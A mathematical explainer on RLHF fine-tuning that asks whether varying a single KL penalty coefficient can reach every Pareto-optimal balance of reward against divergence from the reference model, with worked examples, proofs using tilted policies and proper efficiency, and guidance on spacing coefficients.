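# Whether one KL penalty coefficient can reach every acceptable trade-off in language model fine-tuning

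## The trade-off between reward and staying close to the original model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its responses. Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response, and the user sees a response sampled from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a model viewed this way is called a policy. The usual RLHF objective adds up the scores of the new policy's responses and subtracts a penalty, scaled by a coefficient β, for how far the new policy has moved from the original. Developers tune β to choose between a model that scores higher and one that stays closer to the original, but it is not obvious that tuning β alone can reach every worthwhile trade-off.

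### How the fine-tuning works

The standard procedure goes back to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which applied it to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to make InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models based on GPT-3. Their paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, explains the steps clearly.

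Hired labelers first wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model is the reference policy. Reinforcement learning starts from this model, and researchers measure later changes against it.

Labelers then ranked several responses to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, on those rankings. The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). Training adjusts the network until differences between its scores predict people's choices. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe as a popular choice for this purpose, the probability that a labeler prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

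1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

A one-point lead in reward therefore corresponds to a preference of about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Only differences in reward matter, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues set the average score of human-written summaries to 0 in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020).

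The last stage updates the policy. The model answers prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores the answers, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov and colleagues showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model and train on the preference pairs directly. Their method optimises the same penalised objective, including β, so questions about which trade-offs β can reach also apply to it.

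### Why developers penalise movement

If the last stage maximised only reward, the best policy would put all of its probability on the highest-scoring text, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. In practice, a model loses fluency and diversity as training pushes it in that direction. Korbak and colleagues argue that even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly, nobody would want a model that could write only one thing.

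The paper acknowledges that someone who asks for a translation or a summary may want only the best one. It argues that a full distribution is useful even then, because it gives a measure of the model's uncertainty and because a language model's single most likely output is often poor.

The other common reason for a penalty is limited trust in the reward model. Its training data consists largely of responses from the reference policy or similar models, so its scores for very different text are extrapolations. A policy trained hard to maximize its score can end up producing such text, a failure called overoptimization. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists its symptoms as repeated text, sudden changes of language, and fluent mathematical reasoning with badly wrong answers.

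Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic in their experiments on style. Labelers there judged only whether a continuation had the right style, such as a positive tone. Staying close to the original model was therefore part of the task, and would have mattered even with a perfect reward model. When distrust of the reward model is the only reason for the penalty, the value of staying close depends on how bad the reward model is.

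According to Lambert, penalties of this kind remain the most common form of regularization in RLHF as of 2026. They are less common in the training of reasoning models and agents, where a program can often check the answer and there is no learned reward model to exploit. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert reports that developers now mostly use a small fixed β or, in many recipes for reasoning models and agents, no penalty at all (β = 0), and gives GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples.

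### The penalised objective

Write π for the policy in training and π₀ for the reference policy. The objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over prompts x and over the policy's own responses y. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For one prompt its definition is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)],

with the sum running over all possible responses; the objective uses the average of this quantity over prompts. In words, KL divergence is the average, over the fine-tuned policy's own responses, of the log of how much likelier it makes them than the reference does. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

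Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the fine-tuned policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. Response A is now 1.8 times as likely and contributes 0.9 × ln 1.8 ≈ 0.529 to the KL divergence. Response B is a fifth as likely and contributes 0.1 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.161. The divergence is the sum, about 0.368 nats. It would be zero if the two policies were identical, and it is never negative.

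KL divergence depends strongly on the starting probabilities. If the reference policy had given A a probability of only 0.01, moving to the same 0.9 would have produced a divergence of about 3.82 nats, ten times as much. KL divergence is suitable for keeping the new policy close to the reference because it grows large when the new policy often produces text that the reference would almost never have produced. It also depends on the order of the two policies. Swapping them in the first example gives 0.511 nats instead of 0.368, so KL divergence is not a true distance.

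A real language model has too many possible responses to sum over, so trainers estimate the divergence. Lambert explains that they sample responses from the policy, compute the log-probability of each under both models, and average the difference. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that make up the text.

Korbak and colleagues describe the coefficient β as setting how much reward is needed to justify moving a given distance from the original model. Because β is measured in reward per nat, its value means little without the scale of the reward. If every score doubles, β must also double to keep the best policy the same.

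Comparing three policies shows the effect of β. Each starts from a reference model that is equally likely to give response A, which earns a reward of 1, or response B, which earns a reward of 0.

| Policy | Average reward | KL (nats) | J at β = 2 | J at β = 1 | J at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (A half the time) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A 90% of the time | 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.164 | 0.532 | 0.826 |
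| A always | 1.0 | 0.693 | −0.386 | 0.307 | 0.861 |

Each of the three policies has the highest value for some β: the reference policy at β = 2, the 90% policy at β = 1, and the policy that always gives A at β = 0.2. In another set of policies, one may not be the best for any β, and the reason is easiest to see on a graph.

### The attainable set and its frontier

Each policy that the developer could produce is a point on a graph with KL divergence from the original model on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical axis. These points form the attainable set. Higher is better, and further left is better.

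A policy is Pareto-optimal when no available policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. In the example with two responses, the policy that gives A only 10% of the time is not Pareto-optimal, because it has the same divergence as the 90% policy (0.368 nats) but a lower average reward (0.1). The points for Pareto-optimal policies form the frontier, the upper left edge of the attainable set. The reference policy is at the frontier's left end because it alone has a divergence of zero.

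The penalised objective is a weighted sum, also called a linear scalarization, which combines several objectives into one number by adding them with fixed weights. Two objectives need only one adjustable weight, β, because dividing both weights by the one on reward sets that weight to 1 without changing which policy is best.

Emmerich and Deutz (2018), in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization*, recommend asking whether the solutions of any such method are always Pareto-optimal, and whether changing its parameters can produce all the Pareto-optimal solutions. A weighted sum with positive weights always gives Pareto-optimal solutions. For any positive β, the policy that maximises J therefore lies on the frontier, because a policy with more reward and no more divergence, or less divergence and no less reward, would have a higher value of J. This argument does not show whether every point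 on the frontier can be reached with some β.

### A sliding line

Fix β and consider all the points on the graph at which J has some value c. They satisfy

reward = c + β · KL,

which is a straight line of slope β that crosses the vertical axis at height c. Raising c slides the line upward without turning it. Maximising J means sliding the line up as far as it will go while it still touches the attainable set, and the last point of contact is the policy that the objective picks out. A large β gives a steep line, which leaves the set at or near the reference policy. A small β gives a nearly flat line, which leaves the set far to the right, where reward is highest. Turning the line through all slopes in between moves the point of contact along the frontier.

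If the frontier bulges upward everywhere, like the top of a hill, the line can touch each of its points as its slope changes. Where there is a dent, the line rests on the higher points on either side and cannot touch the points inside at any slope.

A made-up case with three available policies shows this in numbers:

- P, the reference policy, has a reward of 0 at 0 nats.
- Q has a reward of 2 at 5 nats.
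- R has a reward of 6 at 10 nats.

Suppose policies P, Q and R have rewards of 0, 2 and 6, and KL divergences from the original model of 0, 5 and 10 nats. All three are Pareto-optimal, since getting more reward means moving further from the original model. If J is the reward minus β times the KL divergence, its values are 0 for P, 2 − 5β for Q and 6 − 10β for R. Q beats P only when β is below 0.4 and beats R only when β is above 0.8, so no β makes Q the best policy. As β falls past 0.6, the best policy changes from P directly to R. On a graph of reward against KL divergence, Q lies below the straight line from P to R, which passes through a reward of 3 at 5 nats.

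Optimization theorists call P and R supported points, because each maximises some weighted sum, and Q an unsupported point. Engineering courses commonly teach this limitation. Lecture slides in TU Delft's *Multi-objective optimization* show the same sliding line and the stretch of frontier that it misses, and de Weck and Willcox list the limitation among the drawbacks of the weighted-sum method in their MIT lectures. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines separate terms for the set of Pareto-optimal policies and the set of policies that maximise a weighted sum.

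The case of P, Q and R depends on having only three policies to choose from, so it doesn't establish that the frontiers of language models have dents. When a model can represent any distribution over responses, the mathematics of KL divergence ensures that the frontier of reward against KL divergence has none.

### What it means for β to reach every acceptable policy

Stated exactly, the question is whether every Pareto-optimal policy maximises E[r] − β · KL for some β ≥ 0. A policy counts as a maximiser even if other policies tie with it. If part of the frontier is straight, every policy on that segment maximises the objective for the β that matches the segment's slope, so the objective does not distinguish between them.

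A developer wants an acceptable policy, meaning one that meets their limits on the outcomes they care about, whether or not it is Pareto-optimal. For example, they might require an average reward of at least 1.5 and a divergence of at most 6 nats. If the only limits are a floor on reward and a ceiling on divergence, then for any acceptable policy that is not Pareto-optimal, there is a Pareto-optimal one that is at least as good on both measures and so also acceptable (assuming the set of achievable outcomes includes its boundary). Therefore, if varying β can reach the whole frontier, it can find an acceptable policy whenever one exists. If the frontier has a dent, varying β may fail to find one. Only Q meets the example limits. A developer who tried every β would find that P has too little reward and R is too far from the reference, and might wrongly conclude that no policy could meet the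 limits.

Hayes and colleagues object more generally to having an engineer adjust a combined reward, look at the resulting behaviour, and repeat until it seems acceptable. They call this semi-blind. The engineer sees only the policies that the chosen weights produce, and the first acceptable one may be far from the best available. The weights are also hard to interpret beforehand, because doubling the weight on an outcome does not generally double the outcome. These objections concern the search itself, so they apply even when the frontier has no dents.

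Training may not find the policy that maximises J. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between specifying the wrong target distribution and failing to approximate the right one. A PPO run that stops short of the maximiser is a failure of approximation, and is not evidence about which policies the objective could in principle select.

Average reward and average KL divergence may also not be the right quantities to trade. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a higher score may not mean a better response. Someone may also set limits that two averages cannot express, such as limits on how the model behaves on its worst prompts. Two policies can then have the same average reward and average KL divergence even though only one is acceptable.

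## Why one coefficient is enough when the model can represent any distribution

If a developer can choose any probability distribution over responses, varying β can select every Pareto-optimal policy except the two at the ends of the frontier, and can get as close to those two as the developer wants. One proof uses mixtures of policies to show that a suitable β exists for each of these policies. Another gives a formula for the policy that each β selects.

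In a small example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy gives A a probability of 0.90, B 0.09 and C, the best response, only 0.01. Its average reward is therefore 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.11.

### Mixing two policies

We can combine two policies, π₁ and π₂, by randomly choosing one before each response, π₁ with probability t and π₂ with probability 1 − t. The combination is itself a policy, tπ₁ + (1 − t)π₂, which gives each response a weighted average of its probabilities under π₁ and π₂.

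When two policies are mixed, the mixture's average reward is the weighted average of their average rewards, with the same weights as the mixture. This holds because average reward is a sum of probabilities multiplied by fixed scores, which makes it linear in the policy.

Its KL divergence is at most the weighted average of the two original divergences. A response with probability p contributes p · log[p / π₀(y)] to the divergence. As a function of p, this expression curves upward (its second derivative is 1/p, which is positive), so its value at an average of two probabilities is no more than the average of its values. Adding up the responses gives

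KL(tπ₁ + (1 − t)π₂ ‖ π₀) ≤ t · KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) + (1 − t) · KL(π₂ ‖ π₀).

For instance, an equal mixture of the reference policy and the policy that always gives C has probabilities 0.45, 0.045 and 0.505. Its average reward is 1.055, exactly halfway between the two policies' average rewards of 0.11 and 2. Its divergence is 1.64 nats, below the halfway value of 2.30.

Mixing also removes the dent in the earlier example with policies P, Q and R. An equal mixture of P and R has a reward of 3 and a divergence of at most 5 nats, while Q has a reward of 2 at 5 nats. If mixtures are available, Q is therefore not Pareto-optimal, and no coefficient needs to reach it.

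*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2024) uses the same two properties for a model that chooses one token at a time. The reward term is linear and the divergence is convex, so subtracting the divergence from the reward gives a concave objective, for which every local maximum is also a global maximum.

### From mixtures to a weight for every point

Suppose we add to the attainable set every point that is worse than some attainable one. The enlarged set contains a pair (k, r) whenever some policy has a divergence of at most k and an average reward of at least r. Its upper left edge is still the frontier.

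This filled-in set is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. For each of the two points, some policy does at least as well. Mixing these policies with weights t and 1 − t gives a reward at least as high as the weighted average of the points' rewards, and a divergence no higher than the weighted average of their divergences. The corresponding point on the segment is therefore in the set.

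By the supporting hyperplane theorem, every boundary point of a convex set lies on a hyperplane that has the whole set on one side. In two dimensions, the hyperplane is a line. The point for a Pareto-optimal policy is on the boundary, because any step up and to the left leaves the set, so such a line passes through it. The line cannot slope downward, because the filled-in set extends without limit both downward and to the right, and a downward-sloping line would have points of the set on both sides. The line therefore either has a slope β of zero or more or is vertical.

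If the slope is a finite β, every policy lies on or below the line, so

reward ≤ c + β · KL

for some constant c, with equality at the chosen policy. Subtracting β · KL from both sides shows that no policy has a value of J above c and that the chosen policy has exactly c. It therefore maximises the penalised objective for this β.

*Supportedness in Multiobjective optimization* (2025) shows that, for any number of objectives, when the filled-in set is convex, the solutions that maximise some weighted sum are exactly the weakly efficient ones, meaning those that no alternative beats on every objective at once. Weak efficiency is looser than Pareto optimality. For example, a policy with the highest possible reward but more divergence than necessary is weakly efficient, because nothing beats it on reward, and it can maximise J when β = 0.

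### The tilted policy

The geometric proof shows that a suitable β exists but does not identify the policy. For β > 0, define the tilted policy as

π_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Tilting multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At β = 1, the factors for A, B and C in the example are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074, their sum is Z = 1.219, and the tilted probabilities are 0.739, 0.201 and 0.061.

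To show that this policy maximises J, write out the divergence of an arbitrary policy π from π_β instead of from π₀:

KL(π ‖ π_β) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_β(y)] = KL(π ‖ π₀) − E[r]/β + log Z.

The second step substitutes the definition of π_β and splits the logarithm. Multiplying by β and rearranging gives

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

The left side is J(π). On the right, β log Z is the same for every policy, and the remaining divergence is never negative and equals zero only when π = π_β. So the tilted policy is the only one that maximises J, and the maximum is β log Z. In the example at β = 1, the maximum is 0.198. The reference policy has J = 0.110, and the gap of 0.088 is its divergence from the tilted policy.

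The identity also implies that in any group of policies, even one that excludes π_β, the policy with the highest J has the smallest KL(π ‖ π_β). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) therefore describes this kind of fine-tuning as matching a target distribution. Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as the result of Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

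*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the tilted solution to work in information theory by Kullback and Khairat in 1966 and Csiszár in 1975. It also notes that varying the coefficient produces policies that achieve the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

The formula requires Z to be finite. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that Z is finite whenever the set of responses is finite or the reward has an upper limit. A language model with a maximum response length satisfies the first condition.

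### Why β is the slope of the frontier

It is easier to follow the tilted policies along the frontier with the inverse coefficient λ = 1/β. Write ψ(λ) for log Z, which is now a function of λ:

ψ(λ) = log Σ π₀(y) · exp(λ r(y)).

Differentiating ψ brings down a factor of r(y) in each term of the sum and divides by Z, which gives the average reward under the tilted policy:

reward = ψ′(λ).

For the divergence, the log of how much likelier the tilted policy makes a response than the reference does is λ r(y) − ψ(λ). Averaging this over the tilted policy's responses gives

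KL = λψ′(λ) − ψ(λ).

Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, use the same formula for language models, and *Beyond Expectation* (2026) derives it for any bounded random variable. In the example, the two formulas give these values:

| λ | β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | log Z | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
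| 0 | infinite | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.110 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.198 | 0.322 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.747 | 0.832 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.138 | 0.837 | 3.573 | 1.812 | 3.673 |
| limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | no limit | 2 | 4.605 |

Differentiating once more gives the slope. The derivative of the reward is ψ″(λ), which equals the variance of the reward under the tilted policy. The derivative of the divergence is ψ′ + λψ″ − ψ′ = λψ″(λ). Dividing the first by the second,

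d(reward) / d(KL) = ψ″ / (λψ″) = 1/λ = β.

At λ = 2, for example, the variance is 0.657. Raising λ by 0.01 adds about 0.0066 to the average reward and 0.013 nats to the divergence, or 0.5 reward per nat. The coefficient β is therefore the reward gained per extra nat at the point where training should stop. The developer accepts more divergence as long as each extra nat adds more than β to the reward.

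Unless every response has the same reward, the variance is positive at every λ. Reward and divergence then both rise strictly with λ, while the frontier's slope falls. The frontier therefore has no straight segments, so each β > 0 selects one point and each point between the ends belongs to one β. But equal steps in λ do not produce equal steps along the frontier. In the table, going from λ = 0 to 1 adds 0.124 nats of divergence, and going from 1 to 2 adds 0.793.

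These formulas also give a proof that does not need the supporting hyperplane theorem. As λ grows from zero, the average reward rises continuously from the reference policy's value toward the highest reward, so exactly one tilted policy has each average reward in between. Let π be any other policy with that same average reward. Since the rewards are equal, comparing J for the two policies leaves

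KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π_β ‖ π₀) + KL(π ‖ π_β).

The other policy has a larger divergence than the tilted one, and the excess equals its distance from the tilted one. For example, the equal mixture of the reference policy and "always C" has a reward of 1.055 and a divergence of 1.64 nats. The tilted policy with the same reward has β ≈ 0.43 and gives the three responses probabilities of 0.31, 0.32 and 0.37. Its divergence is 1.40 nats, which is 0.24 less than the mixture's.

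### More than one prompt

A real model answers many prompts, and the objective averages reward and divergence over them. If the policy can use any distribution for each prompt, its distribution for one prompt doesn't constrain its distribution for another. Maximising J therefore means tilting the reference policy separately for each prompt, using the same β but that prompt's own Z. The formulas still hold if ψ is the average of log Z over prompts.

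With a single β, the marginal reward per nat of divergence is the same on every prompt. Suppose a policy instead used β = 2 on half the prompts and β = 0.5 on the other half. Moving a little divergence from the second half to the first would lose about 0.5 of reward per nat and gain about 2. That policy therefore cannot be Pareto-optimal, and a developer who cares only about average reward and average divergence doesn't need the sweep to include it.

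### The two ends

The reference policy is at the left end of the frontier. No finite β selects it, unless all responses have the same reward. Small departures from the reference raise the reward in proportion to their size, while the divergence grows only with the square of their size. At λ = 0.1, the tilted policy in the example gains 0.0125 in reward for a divergence of 0.00063 nats, or about 20 units of reward per nat. At λ = 0.01, the ratio is about 200. The ratio grows without limit as λ approaches zero, so the supporting line at this end of the frontier is vertical, and some departure is worthwhile however large β is.

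In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, the reference policy had the highest J at β = 2 of the three policies compared. But when every distribution is available, the best policy at β = 2 gives the better response 62% of the time and has J = 0.562, compared with 0.500 for the reference.

The policy at the other end has the highest possible reward and the least divergence among policies that achieve it. It is the reference policy conditioned on the best responses, so it keeps their original proportions and gives every other response zero probability. Its divergence is −log of the total probability that the reference gives the best responses, which is −log 0.01 = 4.605 nats in the example. Tilted policies approach this policy as β falls toward 0 but never reach it, because every β > 0 leaves some probability on A and B. A developer can sample from the limiting policy without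 training by drawing from the reference policy until a best response appears, which takes 100 draws on average in the example.

Setting β = 0 is different from letting β shrink toward zero. With no penalty, any policy that produces only best responses maximises J. Suppose C consists of two responses, C₁ and C₂, with reference probabilities of 0.008 and 0.002 and a reward of 2 each. As β shrinks, the tilted policy approaches an 80:20 split between them, with a divergence of 4.61 nats. At β = 0, a policy that always gives C₂ has the same J, but its divergence is log 500 = 6.21 nats, which is 1.6 nats more for the same expected reward.

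Such ties are common when a program marks answers right or wrong, because many different responses can be correct. Dymetman shows that an unpenalised objective then has infinitely many maximisers, from a policy that repeats one correct answer to one that keeps all the variety of the reference policy's correct answers. In the training recipes that Lambert reports with β = 0, the choice among these policies depends on the optimisation algorithm. If the reward has an upper limit that no response attains, no policy maximises the objective at β = 0.

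### Proper efficiency

Geoffrion (1967) gives a general account of these exceptions in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*. He calls a solution efficient if it is Pareto-optimal, and properly efficient if its trade-offs are also bounded. Bounded means there is a fixed number M such that any alternative that improves one objective also worsens some other objective, with the gain at most M times the loss.

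With two objectives, this condition rules out points near which the ratio of the gain on one objective to the loss on the other has no upper limit. The reference policy is such a point, because the reward gained per nat is unbounded close to it. So is the reference conditioned on the best responses. Moving from there to the tilted policy at λ = 4 saves 4.9 nats per unit of reward lost, moving only as far as λ = 10 saves about 11, and the ratio keeps growing as λ increases. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) states that, with two objectives, a point on the frontier is properly efficient when the slope there is finite and not zero.

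Geoffrion proved that maximising a weighted sum of objectives with strictly positive weights always gives a properly efficient solution. When the objectives are concave and the set of choices is convex, every properly efficient solution also maximises some such sum. Average reward and minus the KL divergence are both concave, and the set of all distributions over a finite set of responses is convex. Sweeping β over the positive numbers therefore reaches exactly the properly efficient policies.

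The missing points matter little for a search over β. Geoffrion also showed, using a theorem of Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell, that in continuous concave problems the outcome at an improper point is the limit of outcomes at proper ones. A developer can find a β that gives a reward of 1.99 or a divergence of 0.001 nats.

The exceptions come from the curvature of KL divergence. *Proper Efficiency and the Linear Vector Maximum Problem* shows that in linear problems every efficient solution is properly efficient. A penalty on total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, makes the three-response problem linear. Any β above 2 then selects the reference policy exactly, and any positive β below 1 selects "always C". But the frontier becomes two straight segments, and β can select a policy between the end points of a segment only as a tie with the rest of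 that segment.

### What the proofs assume

The geometric proof works if, for any mixture of two available policies, some available policy does at least as well on both averages. This is a weaker assumption than allowing every distribution, but a neural network of fixed size may still not meet it, because averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their probabilities, and a restricted set of policies can have dents in its frontier.

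The proofs also define the benefit as the expected reward of a single response. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) instead studies pass@k, the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If a single response is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This is concave in p, so the mixture argument still works when pass@k replaces expected reward in the objective.

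However, varying β in the ordinary objective generally does not trace the frontier for pass@k. Matrenok and colleagues show that the best policy is still a tilted one, but each prompt has its own effective coefficient, β / [k(1 − p)^(k−1)], where p is the best policy's success rate on that prompt. With k = 4, the effective coefficient is about 0.34β when the success rate is 0.1 and 250β when it is 0.9.

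Training must also find the maximiser. J is concave in the probabilities but generally not in a network's parameters, so gradient ascent can stop at a worse policy. Dymetman demonstrated this on the 27 three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three, with a reward of 1 when the first and last tokens matched. The gradients were exact and one of the models could represent the optimal policy, but training from the reference policy still collapsed toward a few sequences when λ was large. Starting from a solution for a moderate λ substantially reduced the collapse.

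Finally, the penalty must be a convex function of the policy. Taking the square root of the KL divergence keeps the same Pareto-optimal policies in the same order but can break this condition. In the example, the reference policy has a square-root penalty of 0 and a reward of 0.11, and "always C" has a penalty of 2.15 and a reward of 2. The policy that β = 1 selects under the original KL penalty has a square-root penalty of 0.35 and a reward of 0.32. This is below the straight line between the other two policies, which reaches a reward of 0.42 at that penalty, so no coefficient on the square-root penalty can select it.

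## How changing the coefficient moves the model along the frontier

Every trade-off between the ends of the frontier has its own β, but a developer doesn't know in advance which β will produce the one they want. To find out, they usually have to train a model for each candidate value. Evenly spaced values often work badly because most of the resulting models are nearly alike, while long stretches of the frontier have no model.

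### The speed of travel

The derivatives found earlier for the slope of the frontier are also the speeds at which the tilted policy moves along it as λ = 1/β rises:

d(reward)/dλ = Var(r) and d(KL)/dλ = λ · Var(r),

where Var(r) is the variance of the reward under the current policy, not under the reference. With many prompts, it is the variance among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, prove the second formula for policies that control robots.

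The policy therefore moves quickly when its responses differ widely in reward, and slowly when nearly all of them get the same reward. In the earlier example with three responses, the reward variance is 0.118 at the reference policy, 0.657 at λ = 2 and 0.203 at λ = 4.

Equal steps in β have even more uneven effects than equal steps in λ. Lowering β by a small amount raises λ by 1/β² times that amount, so the reward rises by Var(r)/β² and the divergence by Var(r)/β³ per unit decrease in β. If the variance is the same at both points, lowering β by 0.001 adds about a thousand times as much divergence at β = 0.1 as at β = 1.

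### A reward for passing a check

The effect is easy to calculate when a program gives each response a reward of 1 for passing a check and 0 for failing. If the reference policy passes with probability p, the tilted policy passes with probability

q = p · exp(λ) / (1 − p + p · exp(λ)).

Each unit of λ multiplies the odds of passing, q/(1 − q), by 2.72. The divergence is q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]. For a reference policy that passes 1% of the time, these formulas give:

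| β | λ | Pass rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7% | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6.9% | 0.077 |
| 0.3 | 3.33 | 22.1% | 0.496 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 60.0% | 2.093 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 99.6% | 4.556 |
| 0.05 | 20 | over 99.9999% | 4.605 |

A developer who trained ten models, lowering β from 1.0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.1, would get seven that pass less than 11% of the time. The other three would pass 22%, 60% and 99.6% of the time. The variance here is q(1 − q), where q is the pass rate, and it peaks when q is one half, which the policy reaches at β ≈ 0.22. Ten evenly spaced values of λ from 1 to 10 cover intermediate pass rates better, giving 3%, 7%, 17%, 36%, 60%, 80%, 92%, 97%, 99% and 99.6%.

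Dymetman proposes choosing a target pass rate μ and calculating the coefficient from it:

1/β = log[μ/(1 − μ)] + log[(1 − p)/p].

To reach a 90% pass rate, β should be 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. If it already passes 90% of the time, β should be infinite. The same β therefore produces different pass rates for weak and strong starting models. A developer can estimate the reference policy's pass rate, p, by running the check on a batch of its responses.

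The formula describes a single prompt, and applying it to an average over prompts can give a pass rate far from the target. Suppose the reference policy passes 1% of the time on half the prompts and 50% on the other half, for an average of 25.5%. For this average and a target of 90%, the formula gives β ≈ 0.31. At that value, the fine-tuned policy passes 21% of the time on the hard prompts and 96% on the easy ones, for an average of 59%. Reaching an average of 90% takes β ≈ 0.17.

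### As β approaches zero

With a pass/fail reward, the limit described earlier is the reference policy conditioned on passing. Dymetman proves that as β shrinks, the tilted policy approaches this limit in three senses. The probability of every response converges to its probability under the conditioned policy. The total variation distance between the two policies, which equals the tilted policy's failure rate, goes to zero. The KL divergence of the conditioned policy from the tilted one, which equals −log q, also goes to zero. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the distance and the divergence are both about 0.0045.

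The KL divergence of the tilted policy from the conditioned policy is infinite for every β > 0, because the tilted policy gives some probability to failing responses and the conditioned policy gives them none. Standard language models also give failing responses some probability, so a developer cannot train one by minimising its KL divergence from the conditioned policy. Reducing β avoids this problem because the model is trained towards a series of tilted policies, and its KL divergence from each is finite.

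These results describe the tilted policies, and a network that cannot represent them may move toward different policies as β falls. Dymetman's experiment with three-token sequences, which pass if the first and last tokens match, also included a model that chose the last token based only on the middle one. At λ = 5, this model put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At λ = 10, it put 97% on one sequence. The conditioned reference policy gives about 49% to the six passing sequences whose middle token differs from the other two, which this model almost never produced.

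This collapse had two causes. The first was a limit on what the model can represent. It cannot pass every time unless it concentrates on sequences it can represent, and the version that best covers the conditioned policy passes only 39% of the time. The second was a failure of optimisation, which took the model from three sequences to one. The same model could have split its probability among all three repeated-token sequences and passed just as often with a smaller divergence, which would have raised the objective.

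### Why a coefficient does not carry over between reward models

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c has the same effect as dividing β by c:

E[c · r] − β · KL = c · (E[r] − (β/c) · KL).

The factor c outside the brackets doesn't change which policy is best. In the pass/fail example, awarding 5 points for a pass at β = 1 produces the same 60% pass rate as awarding 1 point at β = 0.2. Two reward models can rank all responses identically and still need different coefficients, because one spreads its scores more widely.

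Standardising the rewards, as Ziegler and colleagues did, only partly solves this. For small departures from the reference policy, the divergence is approximately Var(r)/(2β²), where the variance is taken under the reference. With a variance of 1 and β = 2, this gives 0.125 nats for any reward. The actual divergence is 0.11 nats for a pass/fail check that the reference passes half the time, but 2.12 nats for one that it passes 1% of the time. Standardising makes the divergence grow at the same rate at first as β is lowered, but the variance then changes as the policy moves away from the reference, by an amount that depends on the whole distribution of rewards.

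Reward models with the same scale can also disagree about individual responses. Dong and colleagues prove that if two reward models' scores differ by at most ε on every response, the KL divergence between the two tilted policies is at most 2ε/β. Halving β doubles this limit, so switching reward models may matter at a small β even if it made little difference at a large one. Their method adjusts the coefficient during training to keep the divergence at a chosen value.

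### Covering the frontier evenly

Long before language models, researchers in engineering design found that evenly spaced weights do not generally give evenly spaced solutions. Das and Dennis pointed this out in their work on normal-boundary intersection, an alternative to weighted sums. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains geometrically when weighted sums can reach every part of a frontier.

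Normal-boundary intersection starts from the two solutions that are each best on one objective. It draws a straight line between them, marks evenly spaced points along it, and searches outward from each point in a fixed direction until it reaches the edge of the attainable set. Das and Dennis proved that evenly spaced points give evenly spread solutions whatever the relative scales of the objectives. De Weck and Willcox warn that if the frontier has a deep enough dent, some of these solutions may not be Pareto-optimal, so the user has to filter those out.

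*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but changes how the weights are chosen. It gives one objective a weight w between 0 and 1 and the other 1 − w, which for reward and KL divergence corresponds to β = (1 − w)/w. Even spacing in w is no better than even spacing in β. Of the nine pass/fail policies for w = 0.1 to 0.9, seven pass less than 10% of the time.

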